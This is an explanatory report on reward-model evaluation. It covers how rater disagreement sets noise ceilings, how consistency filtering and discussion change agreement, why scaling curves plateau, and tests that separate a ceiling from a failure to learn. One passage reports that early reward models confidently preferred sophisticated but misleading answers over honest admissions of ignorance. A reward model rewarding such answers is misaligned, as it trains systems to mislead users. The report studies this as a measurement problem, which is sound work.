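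In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues used people's consistency in a similar way to judge simulations of about 1,000 individuals. They interviewed each person, had a language model answer survey questions as that person, and divided the model's accuracy by how consistently the person repeated their own answers two weeks later, which gave 85%. Self-agreement is usually lower than the best attainable accuracy, so dividing by it makes a simulation look closer to its limit than it is. The 2026 simulation of Baltimore residents described earlier avoided this problem by predicting patterns across a whole survey and comparing them with new respondents.

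### Safety researchers talk it over

Researchers can let raters discuss a question and then revise their answers, instead of asking it again. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) did this in *TASTE* for a benchmark in which models read two AI safety research proposals and predict which one an experienced researcher preferred. This benchmark (hereafter the safety-proposal benchmark) shares its name with the designer dataset but is otherwise unrelated to it.

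The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 prompts. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, judged them in three stages:

1. Four researchers read the proposals for a prompt separately, scored each from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong.
2. They split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements.
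3. Each researcher revised their own scores and confidence.

Baig and colleagues then compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who had not heard the discussion. This kept partners from raising the measured agreement merely by persuading each other.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
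| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

The main result is that agreement rose from 53% for judgments at any confidence before discussion to 68% for strongly confident judgments after it. This increase combines the effect of discussion with the effect of dropping less confident judgments. Discussion alone did not raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards, about chance level.

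After the conversations, agreement between the two pairs of researchers rose among strong-confidence judgments and fell among the rest. If the conversations had mainly corrected mistakes, agreement should have risen overall. Talking may instead have helped researchers learn which of their judgments to trust. In that case, filtering for strong confidence would have selected comparisons with clearer answers without making the others any less contested.

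Some evidence suggests that discussion also removed errors. A language model classified 129 disagreements from the transcripts and attributed 17% to one researcher misreading the proposal, 6% to confusing text and 9% to one researcher not knowing about earlier work. A conversation can fix all of these. Another 23% came from different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from different views of what makes a proposal good. Baig and colleagues also averaged the two partners' original scores, starting from judgments with strong confidence. Agreement was 57%, no better than the 59% for the original scores, and they infer that discussion added information that averaging could not.

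But the 68% comes from only 65 comparisons, and those aren't the same comparisons that gave 59% before discussion. The nine-point difference has a margin of error of about 16 points. All seven researchers who still had strong-confidence preferences after discussion agreed with others more on those than they had on all their original preferences. The researcher who supplied about half of the data gained only two points, though, and the others had between two and eight comparisons each. A cleaner test would measure agreement on the same preselected pairs before and after discussion.

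Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs that a researcher had scored at least two points apart, which raised agreement from 68% to 83% on proposals for the same prompt. Nobody had changed their mind, and agreement rose only because the remaining pairs were easier to agree on.

The finished benchmark has 92 pairs, each labelled by one researcher, with an estimated agreement of 77%. Most pairs combine proposals from different prompts, which often had different raters. To estimate agreement, Baig and colleagues drew a score for each proposal from the researchers who had rated it, so the two scores in a comparison might come from different people. If one person is stricter than the other, the order of the proposals can reverse, because a rater's strictness cancels out only when the same person scores both. Baig and colleagues therefore suspect that 77% is slightly too low. In their blog post,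 they report 83% agreement when one researcher had scored both proposals, but only 50 of the pairs allow this comparison.

The 77% leaves out seven pairs on which the comparison scores tied. Counting each as half a match lowers the figure to 75%. Both figures measure agreement with other researchers, so the benchmark's ceiling is probably higher.

### Removing inconsistent raters

Another approach is to remove people instead of pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets for similar prompts that the same person had scored, and counted scores that differed by 15 points or more on a 100-point scale as inconsistent. They found inconsistency in 20% of cases in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. In the most extreme example, one rater gave harm scores of 100 and 0 to two requests with the same meaning, both asking for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls.

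In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt and answer were identical. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the rater had no real preference in 57% of these, and that in 32% the rater had formed an opinion on the spot from whatever seemed important at the time. One person scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

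Removing the least consistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. Those raters were also more lenient. The correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65, and the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13 points higher than the other half. This suggests that inconsistency isn't only random error, because removing random error should rarely change a verdict except on close calls.

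The paper's summary presents those 13 points as the effect of filtering, but they are the gap between the two halves. Removing the less consistent half would raise the average by only about half as much. The scale may also produce some of the correlation, because someone who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 has much less room to be inconsistent than someone who uses the whole scale.

It is therefore unclear whether the filter corrected the labels or replaced one population's judgments with those of a stricter group. The demographic, political and psychological traits that Ghafouri and colleagues tested explained little of the inconsistency, so the removed raters do not appear to come from one recognisable group. Ghafouri and colleagues also say that nobody yet knows whether such filtering produces better reward models. For a noise ceiling, it is safest to apply the same filter to the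 test labels and to the votes used to estimate the ceiling, and to say that the result applies only to the remaining raters.

A consistency filter also misses cases where raters interpret a criterion differently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can repeat their answers perfectly. Their disagreement then looks like stable taste in repeated ratings, yet clearer instructions might remove it. The rater-by-item variance is therefore not all irreducible, even for a model with no information about the rater.

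### Looking for factions

Stable differences in taste sometimes divide people into groups. The designers in the designer dataset might belong to rival schools, each with a consistent taste, or they might share a weak preference and differ in unrelated ways. The dataset has no repeated ratings, so its creators looked for cycles in the majority vote instead.

Five designers ranked four images for each prompt. A cycle occurs when most designers prefer image A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. This can happen even though each designer's ranking is consistent, because a different group of designers makes up each majority. If the designers ranked the images at random, 21.1% of prompts would contain a cycle. According to the paper, a weak shared order makes cycles rarer than that, while factions with incompatible orders make them more common.

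The observed rates ranged from 6.2% to 15.0% across the nine criteria, and four were significantly below 21.1%. The paper concludes that this rules out factions for every criterion and recommends training one model for all designers instead of separate models for different groups.

A low cycle rate does not rule out factions among the designers. If five designers belong to two factions, one faction has at least three members. If those members all rank the images the same way, they win every majority vote, so the majority order matches theirs and contains no cycles. Cycles need at least three different rankings, and even three groups with unrelated tastes would produce fewer cycles than five designers ranking at random. The results therefore count only against there being several factions whose preferences form a cycle.

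The paper's comparison data support the same conclusion. In MovieLens, a film-ratings dataset often used in recommender research, the cycle rate was 14.6%, also well below the random rate. People clearly have lasting personal tastes in films, or personalised recommendations would not work.

How often each pair of designers agreed is more informative. Each group had a single outlier. In one group, the pair with the lowest agreement included that designer on all five criteria, and in the other group on three of the four. This looks more like one unusual person in each group than two factions, which would form two clusters with high agreement inside each and low agreement between them. But with five people in each group, we can't infer much about designers in general.

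### Models that know who is judging

A model given the rater's identity can beat the population's ceiling, as in the earlier example of raters who want short or long answers. The size of the gain depends on how consistent each person is. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, and everyone chooses their own favourite 90% of the time. A random rater picks A with probability 0.58 (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1), so a model that predicts from the answers alone cannot be right more than 58% of the time. A model that is also given each person's favourite can reach 90%. Its ceiling is the average of the larger of p and 1 − p, as before, but with a separate p for each person on each pair.

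To get near that ceiling on new items, a model has to infer a person's taste from their other choices. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) suggests that there is a consistent pattern to learn. Participants judged emotional scenarios on 17 scales, and each person's departures from the consensus in one half of their data correlated with those in the other half at 0.66, compared with about zero after shuffling the raters' identities. Some of that correlation may come from how people use rating scales, which would not help predict choices between two items.

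Jia and colleagues give the clearest demonstration from 2025 that extra information can raise a ceiling, although they added a written criterion rather than a person's identity. They used each pair twice, with criteria favouring a different answer each time, so a model that ignored the criteria would be right exactly half the time. GPT-4.1 scored 92% with the criteria, compared with 97% for their own model. However, these scores show only how well a model follows a stated preference.

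The memory study is closer to real personalisation, because its reward model received stored facts about the user. The model's accuracy on the clearest pairs was 72.8%, just below the 74–85% range for the personal ceiling. Only one person judged each pair, so we don't know whether the model exceeded the population's ceiling.

Other researchers have tried to infer preferences from a user's past choices. Dsouza and Kovatchev cite 2024 work by Poddar and colleagues, whose reward models learned to distinguish users with different preferences and outperformed existing methods by 10–25%. To show that such a model has passed a population ceiling, researchers would need several people's votes on the same test pairs, other votes by the same people for the model to learn from, and some repeated votes to estimate the personal ceiling.

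### Noise to remove or information to keep

Researchers disagree about what to do with dissenting votes. The traditional view is that they are mostly errors that average out over many raters or that a better statistical model can account for. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that dropping the 10–13% of cases with the largest disagreements raised the weighted kappa from 0.43–0.48 to at least 0.70. But removing the largest disagreements raises measured agreement whatever caused them, and many of the dropped pairs would have passed the filter in the other format.

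Advocates of pluralistic alignment, who want AI systems to reflect a range of values, object that this treats minority opinions as mistakes. They would keep the individual votes and train models to predict how opinion divides, or to adapt to each user. Their approach makes sense for the abstract paintings, where most of the disagreement lasted at least a week.

Ghafouri and colleagues think both sides assume too quickly that a vote expresses a preference. A model that adapts to someone who scored the same greeting at 10, 50 and 100 would be fitting noise. They accept that unstable choices can still be informative, since a person who picks an answer in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for it. They object to more elaborate noise models because different sources of disagreement need different remedies. In their view, answers from people with no opinion should be discarded, confusing questions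 should be fixed, and real differences of taste should be kept.

For predicting votes, the choice is partly empirical. Stable differences between raters are worth modelling only if the model will know something about the rater, and few datasets make it possible to distinguish these differences from errors. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that preference datasets often record when a vote took place, but not reliably who cast it. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small subset of items as an inexpensive check. If people repeat about 75% of their choices, around 290 independent repeats would be enough to measure that rate to within five percentage points.

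## Why a reward model's scaling curve goes flat

Developers track a reward model's improvement with a scaling curve, which plots a score or loss against model size, training data or compute. A plateau is the part of the curve where more scale brings no measurable gain. It can form at the noise ceiling or well below it, so measuring how much raters disagree doesn't explain why a particular model has stopped improving.

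### What the constant term contains

Researchers often describe these curves with a formula called a scaling law:

L(N) = E + B·N^(−α)

L is the loss or error rate of a model with N parameters. The second term shrinks as the model gets larger, and α sets how fast. If α is 0.3, doubling the model's size reduces this term by 19%. As N grows, L approaches E, which researchers call the irreducible loss.

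Despite its name, a fitted E is not a noise floor. If a pair has vote probability p and the model predicts r, then

expected log loss = H(p) + KL(p, r)

H(p) is the entropy of the vote. KL(p, r), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the prediction is from the true probability and is zero only when r = p. E is therefore the average entropy plus any divergence that remains however large the model becomes. In the toy benchmark, the entropy is 0.456. If a family of models levelled off at 0.50 because its training data was inadequate for learning to recognise humour, 0.044 of its E would reflect missing knowledge rather than disagreement.

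In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) equates the irreducible term with entropy alone. That is right if larger models and more data eventually lead to the true probabilities, but a reward model's training votes may be few or come from different people. A common version of the scaling law adds a second term that shrinks as the amount of training data grows. If researchers vary only model size, that term stays constant and becomes part of the fitted E. Training the same models on fewer comparisons can therefore raise the fitted E, even when the test votes are identical.

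Hestness and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, divided a learning curve into three regions. With very little data, models do no better than guessing. Error then falls as a power law until it reaches an "irreducible error region". They attributed this floor to Bayes error and other causes of imperfect generalisation, such as mislabelled training or validation examples, but had seen it only on toy problems. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) attributes the floor only to randomness in the data.

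### Two curves through the same four points

Even the value of E is hard to estimate. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models of several sizes on 26 million curated preference pairs. The table shows the error rates of four of these models on the Chatbot Arena votes that Frick and colleagues collected, next to two scaling-law curves, one with E = 0 and α = 0.064 and the other with E = 25% and α = 0.305.

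| Parameters | Measured error | Curve with E = 0 | Curve with E = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 34.7% | 34.7% | 34.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 32.4% | 32.5% | 32.1% |
| 4 billion | 30.5% | 30.7% | 30.4% |
| 8 billion | 29.4% | 29.4% | 29.4% |
| 80 billion | – | 25.4% | 27.2% |
| 800 billion | – | 21.9% | 26.1% |
| Unlimited | – | 0% | 25% |

Both curves pass within 0.4 percentage points of all four measurements, which is less than each measurement's margin of error of about 0.7 points. Yet one curve levels off at 75% accuracy and the other at 100%. The measurements can't rule out 100%, even though it makes no sense for a website where visitors disagree. Repeated votes on the same pairs could rule it out by showing how much visitors disagree, since E can't be lower than the error that disagreement makes unavoidable, but Chatbot Arena has only one vote per pair.

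Researchers who study language models have the same problem, even with many more data points. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, fitted the standard scaling law to four published sets of training runs, then searched for other parameter values that fitted at least as well. When they extrapolated the curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run, the compute needed to reach the same loss differed between curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. Imperfect optimisation caused part of the spread, but in a synthetic example, two curves whose fit was within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of 74.6.

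In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted curves to separate samples of small training runs. The curves agreed near the data but had widely different values of E. When they compared two language model designs, one eventually overtook the other if each had its own E, but not if they shared one. They conclude that estimates of E are unreliable until the curve begins to level off.

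Leaving E out of the formula doesn't solve the problem. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that omitting it changed the fitted exponent by nearly a factor of two for six language models in the Pythia series. *Skaling* (2026) instead fits the differences in loss between pairs of runs, where E cancels out, and estimates E afterwards. On one dataset, this reduced the error of distant extrapolations from 2.46% to 0.79%.

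Published margins of error can also be misleading. The paper that popularised this law reported confidence intervals so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 experiments, but it probably used fewer than 500, according to *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024).

### Small steps in an early study

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, made one of the first detailed studies of how reward models scale. They trained seven models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers supplied the votes by talking to a chatbot and choosing the better of two answers at each turn. On the votes about helpfulness, accuracy roughly followed

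accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P/10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D/80,000)

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training comparisons. Bai and colleagues don't give the base of the logarithm. If it is natural, ten times as many parameters add 1.6 percentage points and ten times as much data adds 3.5. If it is base 10, the gains are only 0.7 and 1.5 points.

Later results also depend on the dataset. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained models on four public datasets and found the largest average gains on SafeRLHF, at 2.4–4.7% per doubling of the data. On all four datasets, the larger models gained less from a doubling than the smaller ones. The paper also cites an earlier estimate of 1.1% per doubling for summaries.

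The formula has no term for a ceiling, so it can't hold indefinitely. On about 320 test examples, Bai and colleagues' researchers agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, which gives a clue to where the ceiling might be. If two crowdworkers also agreed 63% of the time, the single-label ceiling would be between 63% and 75.5%, and a model at 72% would have little room to improve. But the researchers may have used different standards from the crowdworkers, and the models were several points less accurate on these examples than on the full test set.

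### When the labels or the test flatten the curve

Some plateaus occur at the noise ceiling. A model at the ceiling makes most of its errors on pairs that split annotators almost evenly, and models with different designs and training data should level off at about the same score.

In other cases the model is still improving, but accuracy doesn't show it because accuracy changes only when a model switches to the other item in a pair. Suppose 75% of people prefer one answer to another, and a small model gives that answer a probability of 0.55 while a larger one gives it the correct 0.75. Both models choose the same answer, so their accuracy is the same, but the expected log loss falls from 0.65 to 0.56. A flat accuracy curve with a falling loss curve means the model is still learning how strong preferences are.

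A small test set can also fail to detect a real slope. Suppose a model ten times larger is 1.6 points more accurate, the larger of the two possible gains in the formula from Bai and colleagues, and the two models disagree on 15% of pairs. With 500 test pairs, the difference in their scores has a margin of error of 3.4 points. With the 92 pairs of the safety-proposal benchmark, the margin would be about eight points. Detecting the gain four times out of five would take about 4,600 pairs. This problem shows up as a confidence interval wide enough to include both a flat line and a useful gain.

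### When the training data flatten the curve

A reward model learns what its training raters like, and the test raters may like something else. If they do, scaling fits the model more closely to the training raters' preferences, so its loss on new examples from the training source keeps falling while its test score stays flat or gets worse. In the study by Bai and colleagues, models trained mainly to judge either helpfulness or harmlessness scored far below chance on the other quality, which disagreement among raters cannot explain.

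More data from the same source may not help either. Shen and colleagues also tested their models on RewardBench, which covers chat, reasoning and safety. For most datasets, adding examples did not improve scores on most tasks, and for some it lowered them. In one comparison, 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF gave better results than 140,000 from HH-RLHF, Bai and colleagues' dataset.

For the same reason, a smooth scaling law on a model's own validation data doesn't guarantee better predictions of human votes. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports that validation loss fell as a power law as training compute grew (R² = 0.991). To find out whether predictions of human votes also improved, researchers need to plot the score on those votes separately.

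Better training data removed an apparent plateau on the Chatbot Arena votes. Among earlier open reward models, one with 8 billion parameters scored 62.2%, one with 27 billion scored 63.6%, and two with 70 billion scored 64.2%, so scores seemed to be levelling off near 64%. The new Skywork series passed that level with only 0.6 billion parameters and reached 70.6% with 8 billion, which puts the ceiling at about 70% or higher.

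Liu, Zeng and colleagues also found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used, directly or indirectly, the same base model or very similar training data. Such models can stop at similar scores because they have the same weaknesses. In the team's experiments, adding curated preference pairs kept improving the results, but adding uncurated pairs did not.

A model may also rely on length or formatting. If people choose the longer answer on 62% of test pairs, a model that always picks the longer answer will be right 62% of the time, whatever its size. Scaling up may not fix this if the longer answer was usually better in the training pairs too, because the model doesn't learn from those pairs to separate length from quality.

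The models that Bai and colleagues trained also tended to favour answers that sounded thorough. On a separate set of comparisons, their largest model was confidently wrong three times, each time preferring a sophisticated but misleading answer to one that admitted ignorance. The opposite mismatch is also possible. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that its larger models became more neutral about style while some of the test labels still favoured it.

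### When the model flattens the curve

A reward model gives each answer a single number, which cannot represent every pattern of preferences. Suppose three equal groups of people rank three answers as A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. A model that predicted the preference for each pair separately could match 67% of votes. Any set of scores gets at least one of the three pairs wrong, which limits accuracy to 56%.

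Mixed preferences can distort a model's probabilities even when there is no cycle. If 80% of people have the first ranking and 10% have each of the others, then 90% prefer A to B, 90% prefer B to C, and 80% prefer A to C. Given the first two figures, the Bradley–Terry formula would put the third at 98.8%. The model can still choose the more popular answer in every pair, but its log loss cannot reach the floor.

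This limit applies only when the same answers appear in several comparisons. If a benchmark has one pair per prompt, some set of scores can match every vote probability exactly. On benchmarks with more pairs per prompt, a model that reads both answers together should beat one that scores them separately.

A curve can also be flat because the models are too small to have started learning the task. Bai and colleagues found a sharp change on a dataset of summaries, somewhere between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters. They thought it might be related to the six-billion-parameter model that had written the summaries. A researcher who tested only models below the threshold could mistake the flat start of the curve for a final plateau. At a flat start, scores are close to chance or to what a simple rule would score, such as choosing the longer answer.

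A curve can also go flat when the training data grow but the model is too small to keep learning from them. In speech recognition, Hestness and colleagues saw a model with 1.7 million parameters level off at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. A model with 87 million parameters stayed close to the trend for longer. Enlarging the model moves this kind of plateau but not a noise ceiling.

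Poor training settings can hide a scaling law. Lourie and colleagues trained language models with 4 to 34 million parameters and varied how many combinations of settings they tried. With 4 combinations for each size, they saw no scaling law, and with 16 they couldn't estimate one reliably. The law was clearly visible with 64 combinations and accurate with 256. Small models were especially sensitive to these settings, so trying only a few combinations at every size may distort the slope.

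### Noise in training labels and noise in test labels

Disagreement among the people who label the training data has a different effect from disagreement among those who label the test. Suppose someone flips each training label at random with probability ε. The share of votes for the first item changes from p to

ε + (1 − 2ε)p

As long as ε is below one half, the more popular item stays more popular. A model that learned the noisy preference shares perfectly would make the same choices as before, only with less confidence. If ε is 0.3, a 90% preference becomes a 66% preference. Its distance from an even split shrinks from 40 percentage points to 16, so the model needs roughly six times as many comparisons to detect it. Noisy training labels therefore slow learning, but more data can often compensate.

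If 30% of the test labels are flipped at random, even a perfect model would score only 70%, and a model that was right on 90% of the original labels would score 66%. The noise also makes gains look smaller, so an improvement from 85% to 90% would appear as one from 64% to 66%. More training data can't undo this, and more test pairs only make the measurement of the lower score more precise. The remedy is to collect more votes on each test pair and use the majority.

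Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in each of their four datasets. Depending on the dataset and model, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, and their probabilities moved towards 0.5, as the formula predicts. Shen and colleagues call all four datasets extremely resistant to noise, but this overstates the lowest result, because random guessing is already right half the time. If a model's best accuracy were 70%, keeping 79% of it would leave 55%, five points above chance.

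More training votes average out only random noise. If raters consistently favour long answers or the answer on the left, the model will learn that bias more precisely from more votes. Training and test labels often come from the same votes, in which case random disagreement both slows learning and lowers the ceiling.

### Why disagreement cannot make the test loss rise

Log loss on a fixed test sometimes gets worse as a model grows. If the expected loss rises, the predictions must have moved further from the vote probabilities. The noise ceiling can't cause the rise, because the entropy of the votes is the same for every model.

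A larger model can become overconfident while its accuracy stays flat. If 75% of people prefer an answer and the larger model gives that answer a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.75, the expected loss rises from 0.56 to 1.16, but accuracy stays at 75%. The accuracy curve would look like that of a model at its ceiling.

A mismatch between training and test raters can have the same effect. If 80% of the training raters prefer an answer but only 60% of the test raters do, a small model that has learned only part of the pattern might happen to predict 0.6, which gives the lowest possible test loss, 0.67. A larger model that has fully learned the training raters' preference would predict 0.8 and have a loss of 0.78. Both models would have an accuracy of 60%.

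Chance can also move the measured loss slightly, because the test set contains a limited number of votes. A large or steady rise in loss, or a fall in accuracy, still needs another explanation.

### Adding noise to a known reward

It is hard to tell from human votes whether a model has stopped learning, because nobody knows the true preferences. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) avoided this problem by using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of truth. This model compared answers to 1,000 prompts from LMArena. They then trained smaller reward models, with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons.

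In each test, a small model chose the best of up to 8,192 candidate answers to each of 128 new prompts, and the 70-billion-parameter model scored its choices. Their improvement over an average answer grew roughly in proportion to √(log M), where M is the number of training comparisons. For the smallest model, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation.

The formula assumes that the rewards of different answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of k answers is then on average at most σ√(2 ln k) above the mean, and M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. Each further gain of the same size therefore requires many more comparisons. By this formula, raising M from 600 to 6,000 gives the same gain as then raising it to about 85,000, or from there to about 1.7 million. On a linear axis, such a curve soon looks flat, although it has no ceiling.

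Aouad and colleagues then made the votes noisy by drawing each one at random according to the Bradley–Terry formula, which changed 33.6% of the labels. The two smaller models still followed the same trend, with a somewhat looser fit (R² between 0.947 and 0.963). A perfect model scored on similarly noisy votes would have been right only about 66% of the time. Accuracy on the votes could therefore have been close to its limit while more training data still helped the small models choose better answers.

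The experiment doesn't establish the exact shape of the curve, since a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest model. The noise was also the easiest kind to average out, because every vote came from the same underlying reward, with no factions, shared biases or changes of mind. Aouad and colleagues suggest testing the law on human preferences next.

The theory also includes a different cause of plateaus. Developers usually limit how far training may move a chatbot from its original behaviour. If that limit stays fixed, the answers eventually can't improve further, however much preference data the developers add.

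Best-of-N selection, in which a reward model picks from N candidate answers, can also stall when the model's scores are a poor guide to answer quality. In *Test-Time Personalization* (2026), the scores of two reward models shared by all users had almost no effective correlation with quality, so their curves stayed nearly flat as the number of candidates grew.

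## Tests that tell a ceiling from a failure to learn

When a reward model's accuracy stops rising with scale, seven tests can help an evaluator tell whether it has reached the noise ceiling. Some can settle the question in only one direction. For example, finding a predictor that beats the plateau proves there was more to learn, but failing to find one proves little.

### 1. Compute the ceiling and the normalised score

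The evaluator first estimates the ceiling for the exact type of label in the test, whether single votes or the majority of a panel of known size. The normalised score then places the model between chance and that ceiling:

normalised score = (score − chance) / (ceiling − chance)

A model at the ceiling should have a normalised score of about 1, and a model that has learned nothing about 0. In the toy benchmark, p is 0.95 on 40% of pairs, 0.75 on 30% and 0.5 on 30%, which gives a single-label ceiling of 0.755. A model that matches 68% of single votes has a normalised score of (0.68 − 0.5)/(0.755 − 0.5), or about 0.71.

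If the evaluator knew only that two raters agree 70% of the time, the ceiling could be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.82, and the normalised score from about 0.57 to 0.90. The score therefore needs an interval that covers uncertainty about both the ceiling and the model's accuracy. Duan gives such intervals for the signals that predict which mathematics problems a language model will improve on. The signals capture 19% to 48% of the explainable variance for one base model and 14% to 38% for the other (95% intervals), so they probably miss more than half of it in both cases.

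Using pairwise agreement as the ceiling makes a model look closer to its limit than it is, while using raw vote shares from a few raters makes it look further away. A normalised score well above 1 suggests leaked test labels or a ceiling estimated from the wrong group of raters.

### Completeness in economics

Economists use the same ratio to judge theories of human behaviour. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, define a theory's completeness as the share of the predictable variation that it captures:

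completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − irreducible error)

The naive error is the error of a simple rule such as guessing, and the irreducible error is the lowest any model could reach with the same input. If the error is the share of votes a model gets wrong and the naive rule is a coin toss, completeness equals the normalised score.

A small example in the paper shows why a model's error alone can't distinguish a ceiling from a failure to learn. The model predicts a 50% chance of some outcome whenever exactly one of two features is present. That is correct in the first version, but in the second the true chance is 10% when only the first feature is present and 90% when only the second is. The model's average squared error is 0.125 in both versions, but the best possible error is 0.125 in the first and 0.045 in the second.

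To estimate the irreducible error, Fudenberg and colleagues used data with many answers to each question. In one dataset, 179 students in Zurich stated the guaranteed amount of money they considered equivalent to each of 50 lotteries. The best single prediction for a lottery is its average answer, which predicted new answers with a mean squared error of 65.58. Cumulative prospect theory, a leading account of how people make risky choices, had an error of 68.43, and the naive rule had an error of 103.81. The theory was therefore 92% complete, even though 68.43 looks like a large error. Repeating the estimate with only 70% of the data gave almost the same irreducible error, which suggests there were enough answers. Few preference benchmarks could pass that check, because they have at most five votes per pair.

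Completeness depends on the information the model is given. When Fudenberg and colleagues sorted the students into three groups by their answers to a few of the lotteries, the irreducible error fell to 55.45. Similarly, the noise ceiling rises when a reward model has information about the rater.

A theory's completeness may also come from having been fitted to similar data. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) measures this by taking each theory's parameters from earlier literature instead of fitting them. Prospect theory kept 66% of its fitted completeness, but a rival theory, disappointment aversion, kept only 3%. The equivalent for reward models would be to compare a model trained elsewhere with one trained on votes from the benchmark's own population.

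### When the ceiling is close to chance

Normalised scores become unstable when the ceiling is near chance, because the calculation then divides by a number close to zero. If the ceiling is 0.85, an error of two percentage points in the model's accuracy changes the normalised score by about 0.06. If the ceiling is 0.55, the same error changes it by 0.40.

The recordings of commercial synthetic speech that Asonitis and colleagues studied are an extreme case. The ceiling could be anywhere from 0.53 to about 0.67, so the best metric's accuracy of 0.528 could mean a normalised score anywhere from 0.16 to 0.93. Including the margin of error on the accuracy widens that range to between 0.05 and 1.6.

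A narrow gap between chance and the ceiling is not a problem if researchers have measured it precisely. Fudenberg and colleagues asked people to make up sequences of eight coin flips, then tried to predict the eighth flip from the first seven. Always predicting a 50% chance of heads gives a squared error of 0.25, and the irreducible error was 0.2441, so a perfect model could reduce the error by only 0.0059. The best theory reduced it by 0.0008, which is 0.3% of the total error but 14% of the achievable reduction.

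This theory had learned something but was far from the ceiling. The paper reports a standard error of 0.0007 for the theory's error, which would make the improvement indistinguishable from zero, but the formula behind that number measures the spread across ten subsets of the data. The standard error of their average is only about a third as large. With 21,975 sequences, the 14% then has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, or somewhat more because each person wrote many sequences.

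When the gap is both narrow and imprecise, as it is for the speech recordings, evaluators should report the raw score, chance and the range for the ceiling, and leave out the ratio.

### 2. Break accuracy down by vote margin

The next test groups the pairs by how lopsided their votes were and measures accuracy in each group. A model at the ceiling makes most of its errors on close votes, while one that has failed to learn something may also make errors on pairs where nearly everyone agrees.

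Two models on the toy benchmark can both score about seven points below the 75.5% ceiling for different reasons. Model X picks the popular item on every clear pair (p = 0.95) but has learned nothing about moderate preferences (p = 0.75). It guesses on all the other pairs and matches 68.0% of single votes. Model Y picks the popular item on all the moderate pairs but on only 80% of the clear ones, and it matches 68.3%.

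Evaluators see votes instead of p. The table gives each model's expected accuracy on the majority of five votes.

| Vote | Share of pairs | Perfect model | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 40% | 98% | 89% | 82% |
| 4–1 | 30% | 83% | 64% | 77% |
| 3–2 | 30% | 60% | 51% | 60% |
| All | 100% | 82% | 70% | 74% |

*TASTE*, the paper on the designer dataset, recommends reporting accuracy for each type of vote split alongside the ceilings. The right baseline for each group is the accuracy expected of a perfect model, not 100% on clear votes and 50% on close ones.

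Another test is to compare the choices of a small and a large model on each pair of items. If both models are at the ceiling, they should choose the same item wherever people have a real preference. Models X and Y disagree on many such pairs, and combining X's choices on clear pairs with Y's choices on moderate pairs would produce a perfect model.

Large changes on individual items can cancel out in the overall score. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put long strings of meaningless words before exam questions. GPT-4.1's overall accuracy on MMLU-Pro did not change, but its accuracy on individual questions changed by 4.3 percentage points on average, and on the worst-affected tenth of questions it fell by 19.7 points. These figures exclude chance variation, estimated by asking the original questions repeatedly.

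Another test groups pairs by the model's own confidence. *ReFigBench* (2026) compares an automated judge with people who chose between AI-made reconstructions of scientific figures. The judge agreed with people about half the time when its two scores were less than two points apart, and 87.0% of the time when they were more than ten points apart. Its large margins are therefore reliable, but the low agreement on close scores has two possible explanations. People may be evenly split on those pairs, or most of them may see a difference that the judge misses. Deciding between these explanations would require several votes on each pair, and only 154 pairs had more than one annotator.

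### 3. Add raters to the test pairs

The evaluator can also collect more votes on the test pairs and score the model against the new majority. If the model is at the ceiling, its accuracy should rise as the binomial formula for M(m) predicts. On the toy benchmark, a perfect model's accuracy would rise from 75.5% against a single vote to 82% against the majority of five.

A rise alone is not enough evidence, because Model X would also improve from 68.0% to 70% and Model Y from 68.3% to 74%. Unlike a perfect model, though, both would fall further behind the ceiling, X from 7.5 to 11.9 points and Y from 7.2 to 8.0. When a model picks the less popular item, a single vote may still match it by luck, but a majority is less likely to.

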